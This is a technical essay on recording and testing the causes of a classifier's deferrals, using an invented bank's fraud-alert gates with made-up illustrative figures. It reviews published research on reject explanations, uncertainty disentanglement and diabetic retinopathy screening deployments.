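Alert A has no single cause. Setting any one of its three ratings to zero brings the total below 0.50, so each is necessary for the deferral and none is sufficient. Each therefore has a Shapley share of one third, although doubt makes up 58% of the total, novelty 23% and instability 19%. For alert B, doubt and novelty are both necessary and instability makes no difference, so the Shapley shares are a half, a half and zero, although doubt makes up 76% of the total. Shapley shares divide up the decision, while percentages of the total divide up the score, so anyone reporting a cause has to state which calculation they used.

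Alert C is as unlike the training data as an alert can be, but the classifier still decides it instead of deferring. Novelty can add at most 0.30 to the total, which is too little to cause a deferral on its own.

Setting a rating to zero also makes sense only if zero means that a warning sign is absent. In the forensic system, a $d$ of zero is strong evidence that the computer is clean. With $p=0.5$, $d=0.5$ and $h=0.6$, the fused score is 0.525 and the snapshot goes to review. Replacing $d$ with zero lowers the score to 0.325, and the system classifies the snapshot as likely benign. That doesn't show that $d$ caused the deferral, because the change added evidence instead of removing it. A fairer test would replace $d$ with values from other snapshots and see how often the outcome changed.

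A blended score may still be useful for alerts that narrowly pass every separate gate. An alert can score 0.81, lie just inside the distance limit and get a narrow majority of the 20 models' votes. These three weak signals together may justify human review. The bank could keep its separate gates and add the blended score as another gate, logged under its own name. The sole-cause count for that gate would show how many alerts only it catches, and analysts' decisions on those alerts would show whether it is worth keeping.

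### From the gate to the input

A trigger set identifies the gate but not the part of the alert that tripped it. An analyst who sees "novelty" may still not know whether the amount, the country or the time of day was unusual. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, proposed answering this with a counterfactual explanation, which is the smallest change to the input that would have avoided the deferral. If $r(x)$ is the classifier's certainty about case $x$ and $\theta$ is the threshold, the explanation is the altered case $x'$ that solves

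$$\min_{x'}\ \lVert x-x'\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad r(x')\ge\theta$$

The quantity to minimize is the sum of the absolute changes to all features. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

In the invented two-feature classifier used earlier to illustrate novelty, where $x_1$ is relative payment size and $x_2$ is recent payment count, an alert at (−0.3, 9) triggers both the confidence gate and the novelty gate. Its score of 0.65 is below the minimum of 0.80, and its squared distance of 20.7 from the nearest class center is above the limit of 9.2.

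- To pass the score gate, $x_1$ has to fall from −0.3 to −0.69. The value of $x_2$ makes no difference.
- To pass the novelty gate, $x_2$ has to fall from 9 to about 6. Changing $x_1$ has almost no effect.

Explaining only one gate would mislead the analyst, because the alert would still be deferred if only that gate were cleared. The explanation has to include the changes needed to clear every gate in the trigger set, which is another reason to log all of those gates.

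Artelt and Brinkrolf's group worked with learning vector quantization, a method that stores a few typical examples of each class and gives a new case the label of the nearest one. They tested three measures of certainty separately: how much closer the case is to its nearest example than to the nearest one from another class, its distance to the decision boundary, and an estimated probability. To check the explanations, they added random noise to 30% of the features and selected the cases that the classifier rejected only because of the noise. They then measured recall, the share of the noisy features that the explanation included.

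Across four datasets, average recall was 0.96 to 1.00 for the relative-distance measure, 0.45 to 0.72 for distance to the boundary and 0.75 to 1.00 for the probability. But an explanation can easily get high recall by changing nearly every feature. On the wine dataset, the probability-based explanations changed an average of 12.67 of the 13 features, so an analyst learns very little from a recall of 1.00. The relative-distance results are more convincing because, on the breast-cancer data, those explanations had a recall of 0.99 and changed about 13 of 30 features, although the feature count comes from a separate measurement on ordinary rejected cases.

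Those algorithms work for only one family of classifiers. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2022) presents a version that needs no access to the model's internals. It generates many variations of the rejected case, runs the system on them to see which it rejects, and fits a small decision tree to the results. The tree provides either a ranking of features by importance or a counterfactual.

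Its recall was much lower, at 0.18 to 0.58 for the rankings and 0.04 to 0.50 for the counterfactuals. This is partly because an explanation that changes only one feature can't have a recall above 0.25 when noise affects four of the 13. A single change may be enough to avoid rejection without revealing everything that was wrong. In some settings the tree was also a poor copy of the system. With one classifier on a small liver-disease dataset, it reproduced the system's rejection of the original case only 31% of the time. For each alert, the bank should check whether the tree's decision matches the real gate's, and withhold the explanation if it doesn't.

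Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Even if*, proposed the complementary approach of listing changes that would have made no difference. A semifactual explanation is an altered case $x'$ that the system still rejects, although its certainty is at least as high as before:

$$r(x)\le r(x')<\theta$$

The method looks for large changes to a few features and produces several explanations that use different features. At the invented bank, one explanation might be that the alert would have gone to an analyst even if the payment had been half as large.

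In tests with three classifiers and four datasets, the method found valid semifactuals 40% to 100% of the time, depending on the combination. Each semifactual changed 4% to 10% of the features. Recall of the noisy features was 0.08 to 0.21, which Artelt and Hammer treat as evidence for the method because a semifactual should avoid the features responsible. This is weak evidence, since an explanation that changes one feature in 13 will miss most of the noisy ones whichever one it changes.

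"Even if" statements also suit overlapping gates, and they can be read from the trigger log without extra computation. For an alert from the subsidiary that tripped the score and novelty gates, the screen could show the analyst that the alert would have gone to the queue even if its score had been 0.95. The same kind of statement is true of all 690 alerts with several triggers. Each of the other 1,310 alerts tripped only one gate, and the classifier would have decided the alert without that gate.

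None of the three studies tested whether explanations helped people. Some suggested changes may also be impossible, such as making a new account ten years old. Artelt and Hammer warn that semifactuals could persuade people that nothing they do will change the outcome. A counterfactual that helps an analyst understand a deferral would also help a money launderer avoid the next one, so a bank should show these explanations only to its analysts.

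## Testing whether the recorded causes are right

A "novelty" entry in the invented bank's log means that an alert's distance from the training data exceeded a threshold. The alert may still have been ordinary, because the distance can be large due to a difference that doesn't matter. Gate ablation can confirm that the novelty gate deferred the alert, but not that novelty is the right name for what the gate detects. To check that, the bank needs alerts whose cause it knows independently of the gates.

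### Planting known causes

The invented bank can plant causes, which means picking or creating alerts with one known reason for deferral:

- For ambiguity, five analysts label the same alerts without consulting each other, and the bank keeps those that split them three to two. The analysts see only the features that the classifier sees, because a phone call to the customer could settle an alert that the features leave open.
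- For novelty, the bank trains a test version of the classifier without any branch alerts and then runs it on branch alerts. Withholding a whole label, such as fraud, would test for new classes in the same way.
- For instability, the bank picks familiar alerts that the analysts agree on but retrained models don't. These models have to be separate from the 20 behind the instability gate, or the gate would be almost certain to pass.
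- For policy, somebody checks customer records by hand for alerts that meet a written rule.

A fifth group of ordinary alerts shows how often the gates fire without a planted cause. Here are made-up results for 100 alerts of each kind. An alert can trip several gates, so the rows add up to more than 100.

| Planted cause | Low confidence | Novelty | Instability | Policy | No gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
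| Analysts split | 62 | 8 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Branches withheld | 35 | 58 | 41 | 0 | 21 |
| Retrained models split | 48 | 12 | 81 | 0 | 13 |
| Written rule | 9 | 1 | 4 | 98 | 2 |
| None | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 92 |

The novelty gate caught 58 of the 100 branch alerts (95% Wilson interval 48% to 67%), and 21 passed every gate. Somebody should look at each of the two alerts that the policy gate missed, since a working rule shouldn't miss any.

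The novelty gate fired on 80 alerts, 58 of which (73%) came from the withheld branches. That share depends on the groups being equal in size. It would drop to about 21% if branch alerts were a tenth as common as each of the other kinds.

A count in an unexpected column may still be correct, because a branch alert can also be ambiguous. To check, the bank can run the same 100 alerts through a version of the classifier that was trained on branch data. If the low-confidence gate fires on 12 of them instead of 35, then withholding the branches added 23 low-confidence deferrals, and those low scores were caused by missing training data.

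### Separating noise from ignorance

Researchers have debated a simpler version of this problem, with two causes instead of four. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data and remains however much the model learns. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, so more data can reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) uses the example of a weather forecaster, who can be certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% from very little data.

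The usual way to separate the two uses entropy, $H$, and $M$ versions of a model. If version $m$ gives the probabilities $p_m$, and their average is $\bar p$, then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The formula clearly separates the two alerts used earlier to introduce instability. For the alert that all ten models scored at 0.55, the total uncertainty is 0.69, all of it aleatoric. For the alert where five models gave 0.95 to one label and five gave 0.95 to the other, the total is again 0.69, but 0.20 is aleatoric and 0.49 is epistemic. The formula can't separate novelty from instability, though, because it counts both as epistemic uncertainty.

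Results on real data have been much worse. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested 18 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. For all twelve methods that allow this split, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means that both put the images in exactly the same order. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. Estimates that are this highly correlated are of very little use for identifying the cause.

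They also ran something close to a planted-cause test. For ambiguity, they compared each method's uncertainty with how much human labelers disagreed about a photograph, and nearly all the rank correlations were between 0.37 and 0.46. For novelty, they mixed ordinary photographs with mildly corrupted ones. The Mahalanobis distance detected the corrupted ones best, but it was the only method tuned on those corruptions, and its lead disappeared when the corruptions were stronger. More usefully, it was unrelated to disagreement among labelers, and its rank correlation with an ordinary classifier's uncertainty was only 0.15.

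Correlated estimates of noise and ignorance don't prove that the split between them has failed, as de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) argue in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*. If ambiguous images are also rare in the training data, accurate estimates of both have to rise together. Mucsányi and colleagues had considered this, but estimated that it explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

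De Jong's group prefers to change one cause at a time. They trained models on anywhere from 1% to 100% of the data, which should affect only the epistemic estimate. Separately, they scrambled a growing share of the training labels, which should affect only the aleatoric estimate. They then correlated each estimate with the resulting loss of accuracy. These are the sizes of the correlations for an ensemble that they trained from scratch on ImageNet:

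| Estimate | When data are missing | When labels are noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | 0.97 (ideal: 1) | 0.02 (ideal: 0) |
| Aleatoric | 0.95 (ideal: 0) | 1.00 (ideal: 1) |

The epistemic estimate behaved almost exactly as it should. The aleatoric estimate followed missing data nearly as closely as it followed noisy labels, so a change in it doesn't show which of them caused it. On four smaller datasets, no method fully separated the two kinds of uncertainty.

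This is good support for half the split, in one setting. The correlations are also for whole datasets, and de Jong and colleagues acknowledge that they may not hold for individual cases, which are what a deferral log records. When the team started from pretrained models, both correlations that should have been zero were above 0.9. They suggest that pretraining may have affected the earlier ImageNet results. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the CIFAR-10 correlations were even higher and, by their account, those models weren't pretrained.

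The formula also cannot detect ignorance when all the models give the same probability. If an alert is of a completely new kind and all ten models give "harmless" a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is 0.69, the maximum for two labels, and the formula attributes all of it to noise.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) rejects the two-way division because researchers use the two words for many different quantities. The formula's epistemic term only estimates how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. The estimate can be far off, because the model has to simulate the future data from the little it has seen. The paper instead starts from the decision and measures uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. For a classifier whose mistakes all have a loss of 1, this is the $1-p(x)$ in Chow's rule.

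Even so, in that paper's experiments the epistemic term worked better than total entropy for choosing which examples to label next. A team can reasonably use it for that purpose without recording it as the cause of a deferral.

Later work has added to the doubts. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built 13 datasets with real inputs and artificial outcomes, so that they knew the true uncertainty. Most of the 17 methods they tested measured how widely a model's plausible predictions spread, but missed the error of a model that is consistently wrong. The task was to predict a number, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to classifiers. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) and *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*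 (2026) discuss earlier findings that the epistemic estimate can shrink toward zero as models get larger, sometimes even when training data are scarce.

The most promising response is to derive the two estimates separately instead of from one formula. In *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026), one part of the model is trained to predict its own errors and another to predict label ambiguity. This substantially reduced the correlation between the estimates on five benchmarks without making the predictions worse, but it requires labels that show where people disagree. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), a paper on recognizing facial expressions, checks the aleatoric estimate against disagreement among labelers and the epistemic estimate against changed conditions.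 The invented bank would do well to copy both ideas by scoring each cause separately and testing each score on its own.

### Overlap between novelty and instability

In the invented bank's log, 650 of the month's 10,000 alerts tripped the novelty gate and 570 tripped the instability gate. If the two were unrelated, about 37 alerts would have tripped both, but 300 did, all from the subsidiary.

Part of the excess arises because the subsidiary has many novel alerts and many unstable ones. Of its 1,000 alerts, 600 tripped the novelty gate and 330 the instability gate, so about 198 would trip both by chance. But 300 did, which suggests that the models disagree on these alerts because their training data included too few similar ones.

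To test this explanation, the bank can run the branch alerts through classifiers trained with and without branch data. The instability gate fired on 41 of the 100 planted branch alerts. If it fires on only 9 when the 20 models also train on branch data, most of the disagreement came from the missing data. If it still fires on 38, most of the disagreement has another cause, which the bank needs to fix in addition to the missing data.

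The novelty gate is still useful despite the overlap, because 350 of the 650 novel alerts got stable answers, which may be consistently wrong. In the ImageNet tests, Mucsányi and colleagues found that disagreement among an ensemble's members was often not the ensemble's best measure for detecting corrupted images. If the epistemic estimate does shrink in larger models, relying on disagreement to detect novelty could get riskier with each upgrade.

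### Comparing each gate with confidence alone

A rule can appear to weigh several kinds of evidence when only one of them affects which cases it defers. Yu, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, tested a rule for deciding when a hospital may use a model's prediction without human review. It combines the model's confidence $C$, a score $E$ for the quality of the explanation, and a score $S$ for agreement with clinical guidelines. With the default settings, a prediction goes through if

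$$0.60\,C+0.44\,E+0.16\,S\ \ge\ 0.70$$

In the main test, the model predicted whether each of 1,000 intensive-care patients would stay longer than 72 hours. The rule accepted 765 predictions and deferred 235. Deferring the 235 predictions with the lowest confidence led to the same decision for 994 patients (99.4%). Of the other six, the rule alone deferred three and confidence alone deferred three. The accepted predictions included 141 errors under the rule and 140 under confidence alone.

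The weights are a misleading guide to how much each term matters. Across patients, the standard deviation was 0.113 for $C$, 0.011 for $E$ and 0.004 for $S$. Multiplying these by the weights gives 0.068, 0.005 and 0.0006, so the confidence term varied about 14 times as much as the explanation term.

In 18 other combinations of model and dataset, agreement was 100%. That result adds no independent evidence, because Yu and colleagues used a single value of $E$ and $S$ for each model in these combinations, which made the decisions identical by construction.

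The explanation score affected how many predictions were accepted. A small change in data preparation raised the score from 0.30 to 0.40 for one model, and the acceptance rate rose from 52.1% to 60.1%. If a hospital logged "poor explanation" as a reason for deferral, that reason could help explain where the cutoff lay, but not why one patient's prediction fell below it and another's didn't.

The study suggests a check for any gate. The invented bank can count the alerts that a gate defers, pick the same number with the lowest confidence scores, and calculate the share of deferred alerts that appear on both lists. That share was 232 of 235, or 99%, in the hospital study. For the bank's novelty gate it can be at most 370 of 650, or 57%, because only 370 of those alerts scored below 0.80. Overall agreement is a poor measure because two gates that each defer 650 of 10,000 alerts, with none in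 common, still make the same decision on 87% of them.

A gate that deferred alerts at random would also produce a different list, so to check whether the difference is useful, the bank should count the classifier's mistakes among the alerts that appear on only one list. This check doesn't apply to policy gates, because they aren't meant to predict mistakes.

Two methods can make the same number of mistakes but defer cases for different reasons. *CHASE* (Jhawar, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations of moving pairs of lipid vesicles, which are tiny membrane sacs. The model has to decide whether the two vesicles are connected, and the simulator labels the sequences in which the evidence is too incomplete to tell. "Abstain alignment" is the share of abstentions that fall on those sequences.

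One study compared a standard ensemble with one that tests which explanation, connected or disconnected, better predicts the next frame. Both learned from the same ambiguity labels when to abstain. At 80% coverage, their selective risk was nearly identical, but the second ensemble's abstain alignment was 28.3 percentage points higher.

Coverage limits how high abstain alignment can be. If a system must abstain on 20% of cases and only 10% are ambiguous, alignment can't exceed 50%. The ambiguity labels also use the simulator's definition of ambiguity, and a trial on real vesicles had only 11 cases.

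### When the test gives away the answer

A gate can pass a planted-cause test by detecting signs that the cause was planted. Andrew (2026) encountered this problem in *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs*, which tests whether software declines to answer when a clinical note lacks the evidence. The software had to determine from synthetic notes how a diagnosis and a treatment were ordered in time.

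In the first version of the test, every altered note included a statement that something was missing. Two gates, one using BioClinicalBERT, a language model for clinical text, and the other using a larger general model, abstained on most of these notes, but mainly because of that statement. When a similar statement was added to otherwise unchanged notes, the BioClinicalBERT gate answered 3.4% of them, down from 100%, and the larger model's gate answered none, down from 58.9%.

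Andrew then had the evidence removed without any notice. The BERT gate answered all 81 of these notes, and its accuracy on them fell from 93.8% to 59.3%. The larger model did better, answering 27.7% of the notes with the most thorough removal, compared with 75.6% before. That result needs an independent check, because the same model edited the notes, judged the edits and served as the gate. Andrew also had the model make small edits that kept the evidence, to check for a reaction to rewording alone.

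The invented bank's test could have the same flaw. If branch records use a different date format, the novelty gate may be reacting to the format. The bank can convert the branch alerts to head office's format before the test. It can also convert some familiar head-office alerts to the branch format and see whether the gate fires on them.

### When the cause is undetermined

Sometimes the recorded evidence fits several causes equally well, and the correct entry is "cause undetermined". Zhu and Pu (2026) built such cases into *TelemetrySuffBench*, a test of whether language models can use an AI agent's log to find where a failure began. They planted each fault at a known step. Some pairs of logs look identical to the model, but the fault began at a different step in each.

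Zhu and Pu count abstention as the only correct output in these cases because scoring by accuracy would reward guessing. A model that named one of the two steps every time would be right half the time with no basis for its answer. Prompts that made the models check the evidence first cut unsupported answers by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points for three models, but the other two still answered every case.

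Their results also show that a log can contain enough information to detect a failure but not enough to explain it. With only the fields that fit two common logging standards, the models detected nearly every failure but found the right step at most 0.5% of the time. When the logs left out what the agent had selected at each step, no model found the origin of any failure. The closest equivalent at the invented bank would be a log that records that an alert was deferred but omits the gates' measured values and thresholds.

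The bank can use its planted alerts to find out which trigger sets don't identify the cause. Suppose 69 of the 500 alerts tripped only the low-confidence and instability gates. Retrained models had disagreed on 38 of them, analysts had disagreed on 21, 8 came from the withheld branches, and 2 were ordinary. Recording "instability" for all 69 would be wrong 31 times. By contrast, 25 of the 29 alerts that tripped only the novelty gate came from the withheld branches.

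The bank might name a cause only if at least 80% of the planted alerts with the same trigger set have that cause, after weighting the groups by how common they are in a normal month. It would log the rest as undetermined, along with the trigger set and the causes that remain possible. An analyst may be able to settle some of them later, for instance by finding that one missing document would have decided the alert. Those that remain undetermined should have their own line in the monthly report, because dividing them among the named causes would hide how much the bank doesn't know.

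## Using uneven deferral to find gaps in the training data

At the invented bank, analysts decide 70% of the subsidiary's alerts, 30% of the branches' and 10% of head office's. A manager who saw only those rates might ask for more training data from both the subsidiary and the branches. The trigger sets for the same month suggest that only the subsidiary needs it:

| Gate | Head office | Branches | Subsidiary |
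|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty, share of all alerts | 0.4% | 1% | 60% |
| Policy, share of all alerts | 3% | 22% | 4% |
| Low confidence, share of familiar alerts | 5.9% | 8.1% | 12.5% |
| Instability, share of familiar alerts | 2.6% | 3.0% | 7.5% |

Familiar alerts are those that didn't trip the novelty gate. The last two rows leave out novel alerts because novelty may explain a low score or a split vote. At the subsidiary, 360 of the 410 low-scoring alerts were also novel.

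Written rules are the only reason for 400 of the branches' 600 deferrals. Without deferrals caused only by rules, the deferral rate would be 10% for the branches and 7% for head office. The classifier therefore handles the two kinds of alert about equally well, and more branch data would hardly change the branches' rate.

### What each pattern suggests

Frequent novelty deferrals suggest that the training set lacks cases of this kind. The quickest check is to count the subsidiary's alerts in the training set. If there are none, that would explain the pattern. If there are thousands and the gate still fires on 60% of new alerts, something has probably changed since the bank collected them.

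Low confidence on familiar alerts suggests noisy labels or a missing feature. If analysts used to label the same kind of alert "harmless" one week and "suspicious" the next, the classifier will learn a probability near one half however many examples it gets. The bank can find out which problem it has by asking several analysts to decide the low-confidence alerts twice, first with only the classifier's features and then with the full customer file. If they agree the first time but the old labels conflict, the labels are noisy. If they agree only with the full file, the classifier is missing a feature.

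Instability on familiar alerts suggests that training data are sparse near the boundary between the labels. A few examples then determine the boundary, so it moves with each resample. The bank should label more alerts from that region and see whether the 20 models' votes become less divided.

Frequent policy deferral does not suggest a fault in the training data unless someone wrote the rule because data were missing, as with a temporary ban on automatic decisions about a new payment service. The rule's owner should know whether that was the reason.

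These are only starting hypotheses. A high novelty rate can also come from poor equipment, a harder mix of cases or a threshold that doesn't suit the context, and retinal screening provides examples of all three.

### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines how nurses in eleven Thai clinics used Google's software to screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. The study found that the software's quality thresholds conflicted with the quality of the photographs that clinics with few resources could take.

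The software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to an MIT Technology Review article, *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a quality threshold, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease.

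Better lighting, training on dim photographs or a looser threshold might each have reduced the rejections, but we can't tell which was the right choice from the rejection rate alone. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, wrote that lighting varied among the clinics and that AI systems need training to handle such differences. Her team also changed the study's protocol so that specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records, instead of the clinic automatically referring every such patient. This spared some patients a trip but didn't address the cause of the rejections.

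A study of the software's accuracy from the same period doesn't settle the matter either. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, report that 31.5% of 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites got a referral. That figure combines referrals for signs of retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, unusable images and poor eyesight, so a change in any one of them might not show in the total.

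### Equipment, patients or threshold

Clinics in one country can have very different cameras. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* lists seven models in the Thai national program, with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels. The photographer also matters. In MDedge's report on a comparison of primary-care and eye clinics at Temple University, a researcher suggested that robotic cameras could remove some of the user error in primary care. A clinic can test for both effects by photographing the same patients with another camera, and then with another photographer.

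Comparing rejection rates from different studies cannot replace this. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* used one camera model and identical lighting throughout, and 4 of its 1,996 images were unusable. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study in Liberia, 846 of 3,164 images were unusable. Lighting may account for some of that difference, but the patients and screening systems also differed.

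The Liberian figures show how much patients can affect the rejection rate. The researchers excluded 232 of the 1,589 participants because an eye condition prevented a good photograph. Those participants, 15% of the total, had produced 390 of the 846 unusable images. Without them, the share of images that were unusable fell from 27% to about 17%. The comparison is partly circular because a failed photograph was one of the grounds for exclusion, but it suggests that a clinic with many such patients would have a high rejection rate whatever the training data.

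Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, studied Google's system at 45 sites in India. The system rejected 32.5% of photographs as unusable for patients over 60 and 14.9% for younger patients, probably because older people more often have clouded eyes and pupils that don't widen fully. At those rates, a site where 60% of patients are over 60 would reject about 25% of photographs, and a site where 20% are would reject about 18%. A site manager should therefore compare patients of the same age across sites before blaming the software. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* also lists cataract, swelling of the central retina and pupil size as factors. Eye drops can widen the pupil, so rejections caused by pupil size don't necessarily call for new training data.

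People can also attempt the rejected cases. Specialists judged 596 of Brant's 4,537 photographs unusable, while the software rejected 947, so the specialists could read at least 351 of the photographs it rejected. Brant and colleagues deliberately set the quality threshold high to protect the accuracy of the subsequent diagnosis, and they note that an institution could adjust it.

Two programs with different quality checks can give very different results for the same patients. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, IDx-DR couldn't analyze the images of 438 of 1,716 patients (25.5%). RetCAD advised excluding one or both eyes of 120 patients (7%), but still produced a score for those eyes. Differences between patients can't explain this gap, but the programs' training may explain some of it.

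In *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, the share of unusable studies rose from 12.2% in 2019 to 20.9% in 2021 and fell to 7% in 2023, while the share with possible disease stayed between 11.6% and 17.2%. A training gap doesn't close by itself, so unless someone retrained or reset the software in between, changes in cameras, staff or patients are a better first guess.

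The invented bank can run similar checks on its subsidiary:

| Rival explanation | Check | Result that counts against a data gap |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty software or data feed | Enter 100 of the subsidiary's alerts again through head office's system | Most of them no longer trip the novelty gate |
| A harder mix of alerts | Compare alerts of the same account type, payment type and size at the subsidiary and head office | The deferral rates are about equal |
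| An unsuitable threshold | Compare shadow predictions with analysts' decisions on the 150 alerts that only the novelty gate stopped | The classifier got fewer than 15 wrong |

The limit is 15 because a review counts as a tenth of a mistake. If the classifier got only three of the 150 wrong, the gate would be too strict for the subsidiary, however unusual its alerts look.

A mix effect can mean that the gap is real but in a different place. If the novelty gate defers head office's business accounts as often as the subsidiary's, the training set lacks business accounts, and the bank should collect them from both.

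### Skin photographs from a different device

An experiment on skin lesions allows some of these checks. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish between melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, ordinary moles and benign keratosis. Its training data came from two collections, mainly images taken through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that doctors hold against the skin. The researchers then tested the classifier, without retraining, on 1,376 smartphone photographs.

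The system combines several uncertainty measures into one risk score. It accepts its own answer if the risk is low, sends the case for specialist review if the risk is moderate, and withholds the answer if the risk is high. The last two outcomes are deferrals because a person has to decide.

| | Images from the original sources | Smartphone photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 32.4% | 11.5% |
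| Specialist review | 47.0% | 47.1% |
| Answer withheld | 20.6% | 41.4% |
| Error rate on accepted images | 2.1% | 7.0% |

The deferral rate was 67.6% for images from the original sources and 88.5% for smartphone photographs. Nearly all of the increase was in the highest-risk group. Even with more deferral, the accepted answers were wrong more than three times as often for smartphone photographs as for images from the original sources.

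An unsuitable threshold can't be the whole explanation. When Shakir and colleagues loosened the threshold until the system accepted 34.3% of the smartphone photographs, 12.7% of those answers were wrong, compared with 2.1% at nearly the same coverage on the original sources.

The mix of diagnoses explains part of the drop in accuracy. Moles made up 70% of the original images but 18% of the smartphone photographs, while basal cell carcinoma made up 5% and 61%. To remove this difference, the researchers repeatedly drew 52 images of each diagnosis from both sets. The gap in macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each diagnosis equal weight, shrank from 19.4 points to 14.8, so the mix accounted for about a quarter of it. Because this check measured accuracy, not deferrals, the mix may explain a different share of the extra deferrals.

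The remaining difference doesn't isolate the effect of the device, because the two sets show different patients in different clinics, and 357 of the smartphone photographs lacked the patient's sex, which the classifier uses as an input. Shakir and colleagues rightly avoid attributing the drop to smartphones alone. The risk score also combines its measures, so the deferral rates don't show whether the photographs were novel or merely ambiguous.

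### The confirming experiment

If the rival explanations don't account for a context's deferrals, the best test is to add the supposedly missing data and see whether the problem goes away. At the invented bank, it would work like this:

1. Set aside a fixed test set of 1,000 alerts, chosen at random from all the subsidiary's alerts. Analysts label them without seeing the classifier's answers, and no customer in the test set may appear in the training data.
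2. Draw 1,200 of the subsidiary's deferred alerts at random from other months and have a second analyst check the labels. Choosing the easiest alerts to label would leave out the ones the classifier most needs.
3. Draw 1,200 deferred alerts from head office and the branches as a control group.
4. Retrain the classifier with 300, 600 and then 1,200 alerts from the subsidiary, and separately with the same numbers from the control group. Train several versions at each stage, so that one lucky run can't pass for progress, and set the gates' thresholds by the same procedure each time.
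5. Run every version on the test set. Record how many alerts the gates defer, how many accepted alerts are wrong, and how many of all 1,000 would be wrong if the classifier decided everything.

Here are made-up average results:

| Alerts added | Deferred | Wrong among accepted | Wrong among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 9 of 300 (3.0%) | 180 |
| 300 from the subsidiary | 550 | 14 of 450 (3.1%) | 130 |
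| 600 from the subsidiary | 410 | 17 of 590 (2.9%) | 100 |
| 1,200 from the subsidiary | 300 | 21 of 700 (3.0%) | 80 |
| 1,200 from elsewhere | 680 | 10 of 320 (3.1%) | 172 |

Adding the subsidiary's alerts cut deferrals by 400 and total errors by 100. Adding the same number of alerts from elsewhere cut deferrals by 20 and errors by 8, so the classifier needed data like the subsidiary's, not just more data. Adding the alerts in stages also helps the bank decide when to stop, because the first 600 cut deferrals by 290 and the next 600 by only 110.

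The last column matters because deferrals can fall even if the classifier has learned nothing. Once the subsidiary's alerts are in the novelty gate's reference data, the gate lets similar alerts through. If deferrals fell to 300 but the classifier would still get 180 of the 1,000 wrong, the new data would mostly have reduced how often the gate defers. If neither deferrals nor errors fell, noisy labels or a missing feature would be a more likely cause than a shortage of examples. If the control group helped as much as the subsidiary's alerts, the training set was probably too small in general.

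Kisielewicz and colleagues ran a simpler version of this test in web security, training a model with and without path traversal attacks. This is good evidence of a data gap, but comparing a model trained with all of these attacks to one trained with none can't show how many examples would have been enough. In dermatology, Shakir and colleagues cite Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), who found that adapting models to a more diverse set of skin images narrowed the differences in their performance.

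### Confident mistakes

Uneven deferral can't reveal a gap in a context where the classifier is confident but wrong, because high coverage makes that context look like the best-performing one.

*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a case of this in Moga, India. The software accepted 682 of 686 eyes, so a deferral report would have shown almost no problem. Human graders found 50 of the eyes impossible to grade, 21 of them with cataracts, but the software had accepted 46 of those 50, which it should have deferred. It also detected only 9 of the 34 cases of diabetic macular edema (swelling of the central retina).

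Retraining on deferred cases won't fix this, because the mistakes never reach an analyst who could correct the label. If the bank adds only deferred alerts to its training set each month, the classifier will improve where it was unsure and may stay wrong everywhere else. The bank therefore needs to audit a random sample of the alerts the classifier decided itself.

Suppose 5% of the automatic decisions in some context are wrong. The chance that a random sample of $n$ contains at least one of the mistakes is

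$$1-0.95^n$$

$n$ has to be at least 59 for a 95% chance and at least 90 for a 99% chance. This assumes that the auditor recognizes every mistake. An auditor who catches nine in ten would need 66 alerts for a 95% chance.

The bank has to draw the 59 audits separately in each context. Only 300 of its 8,000 automatic decisions each month are the subsidiary's, so a random 59 from the whole bank would include about two of them. Reaching 59 from the subsidiary that way would take almost 1,600 audits. Sampling the subsidiary directly takes only 54, because with just 300 alerts, each audit noticeably reduces the number left to check.

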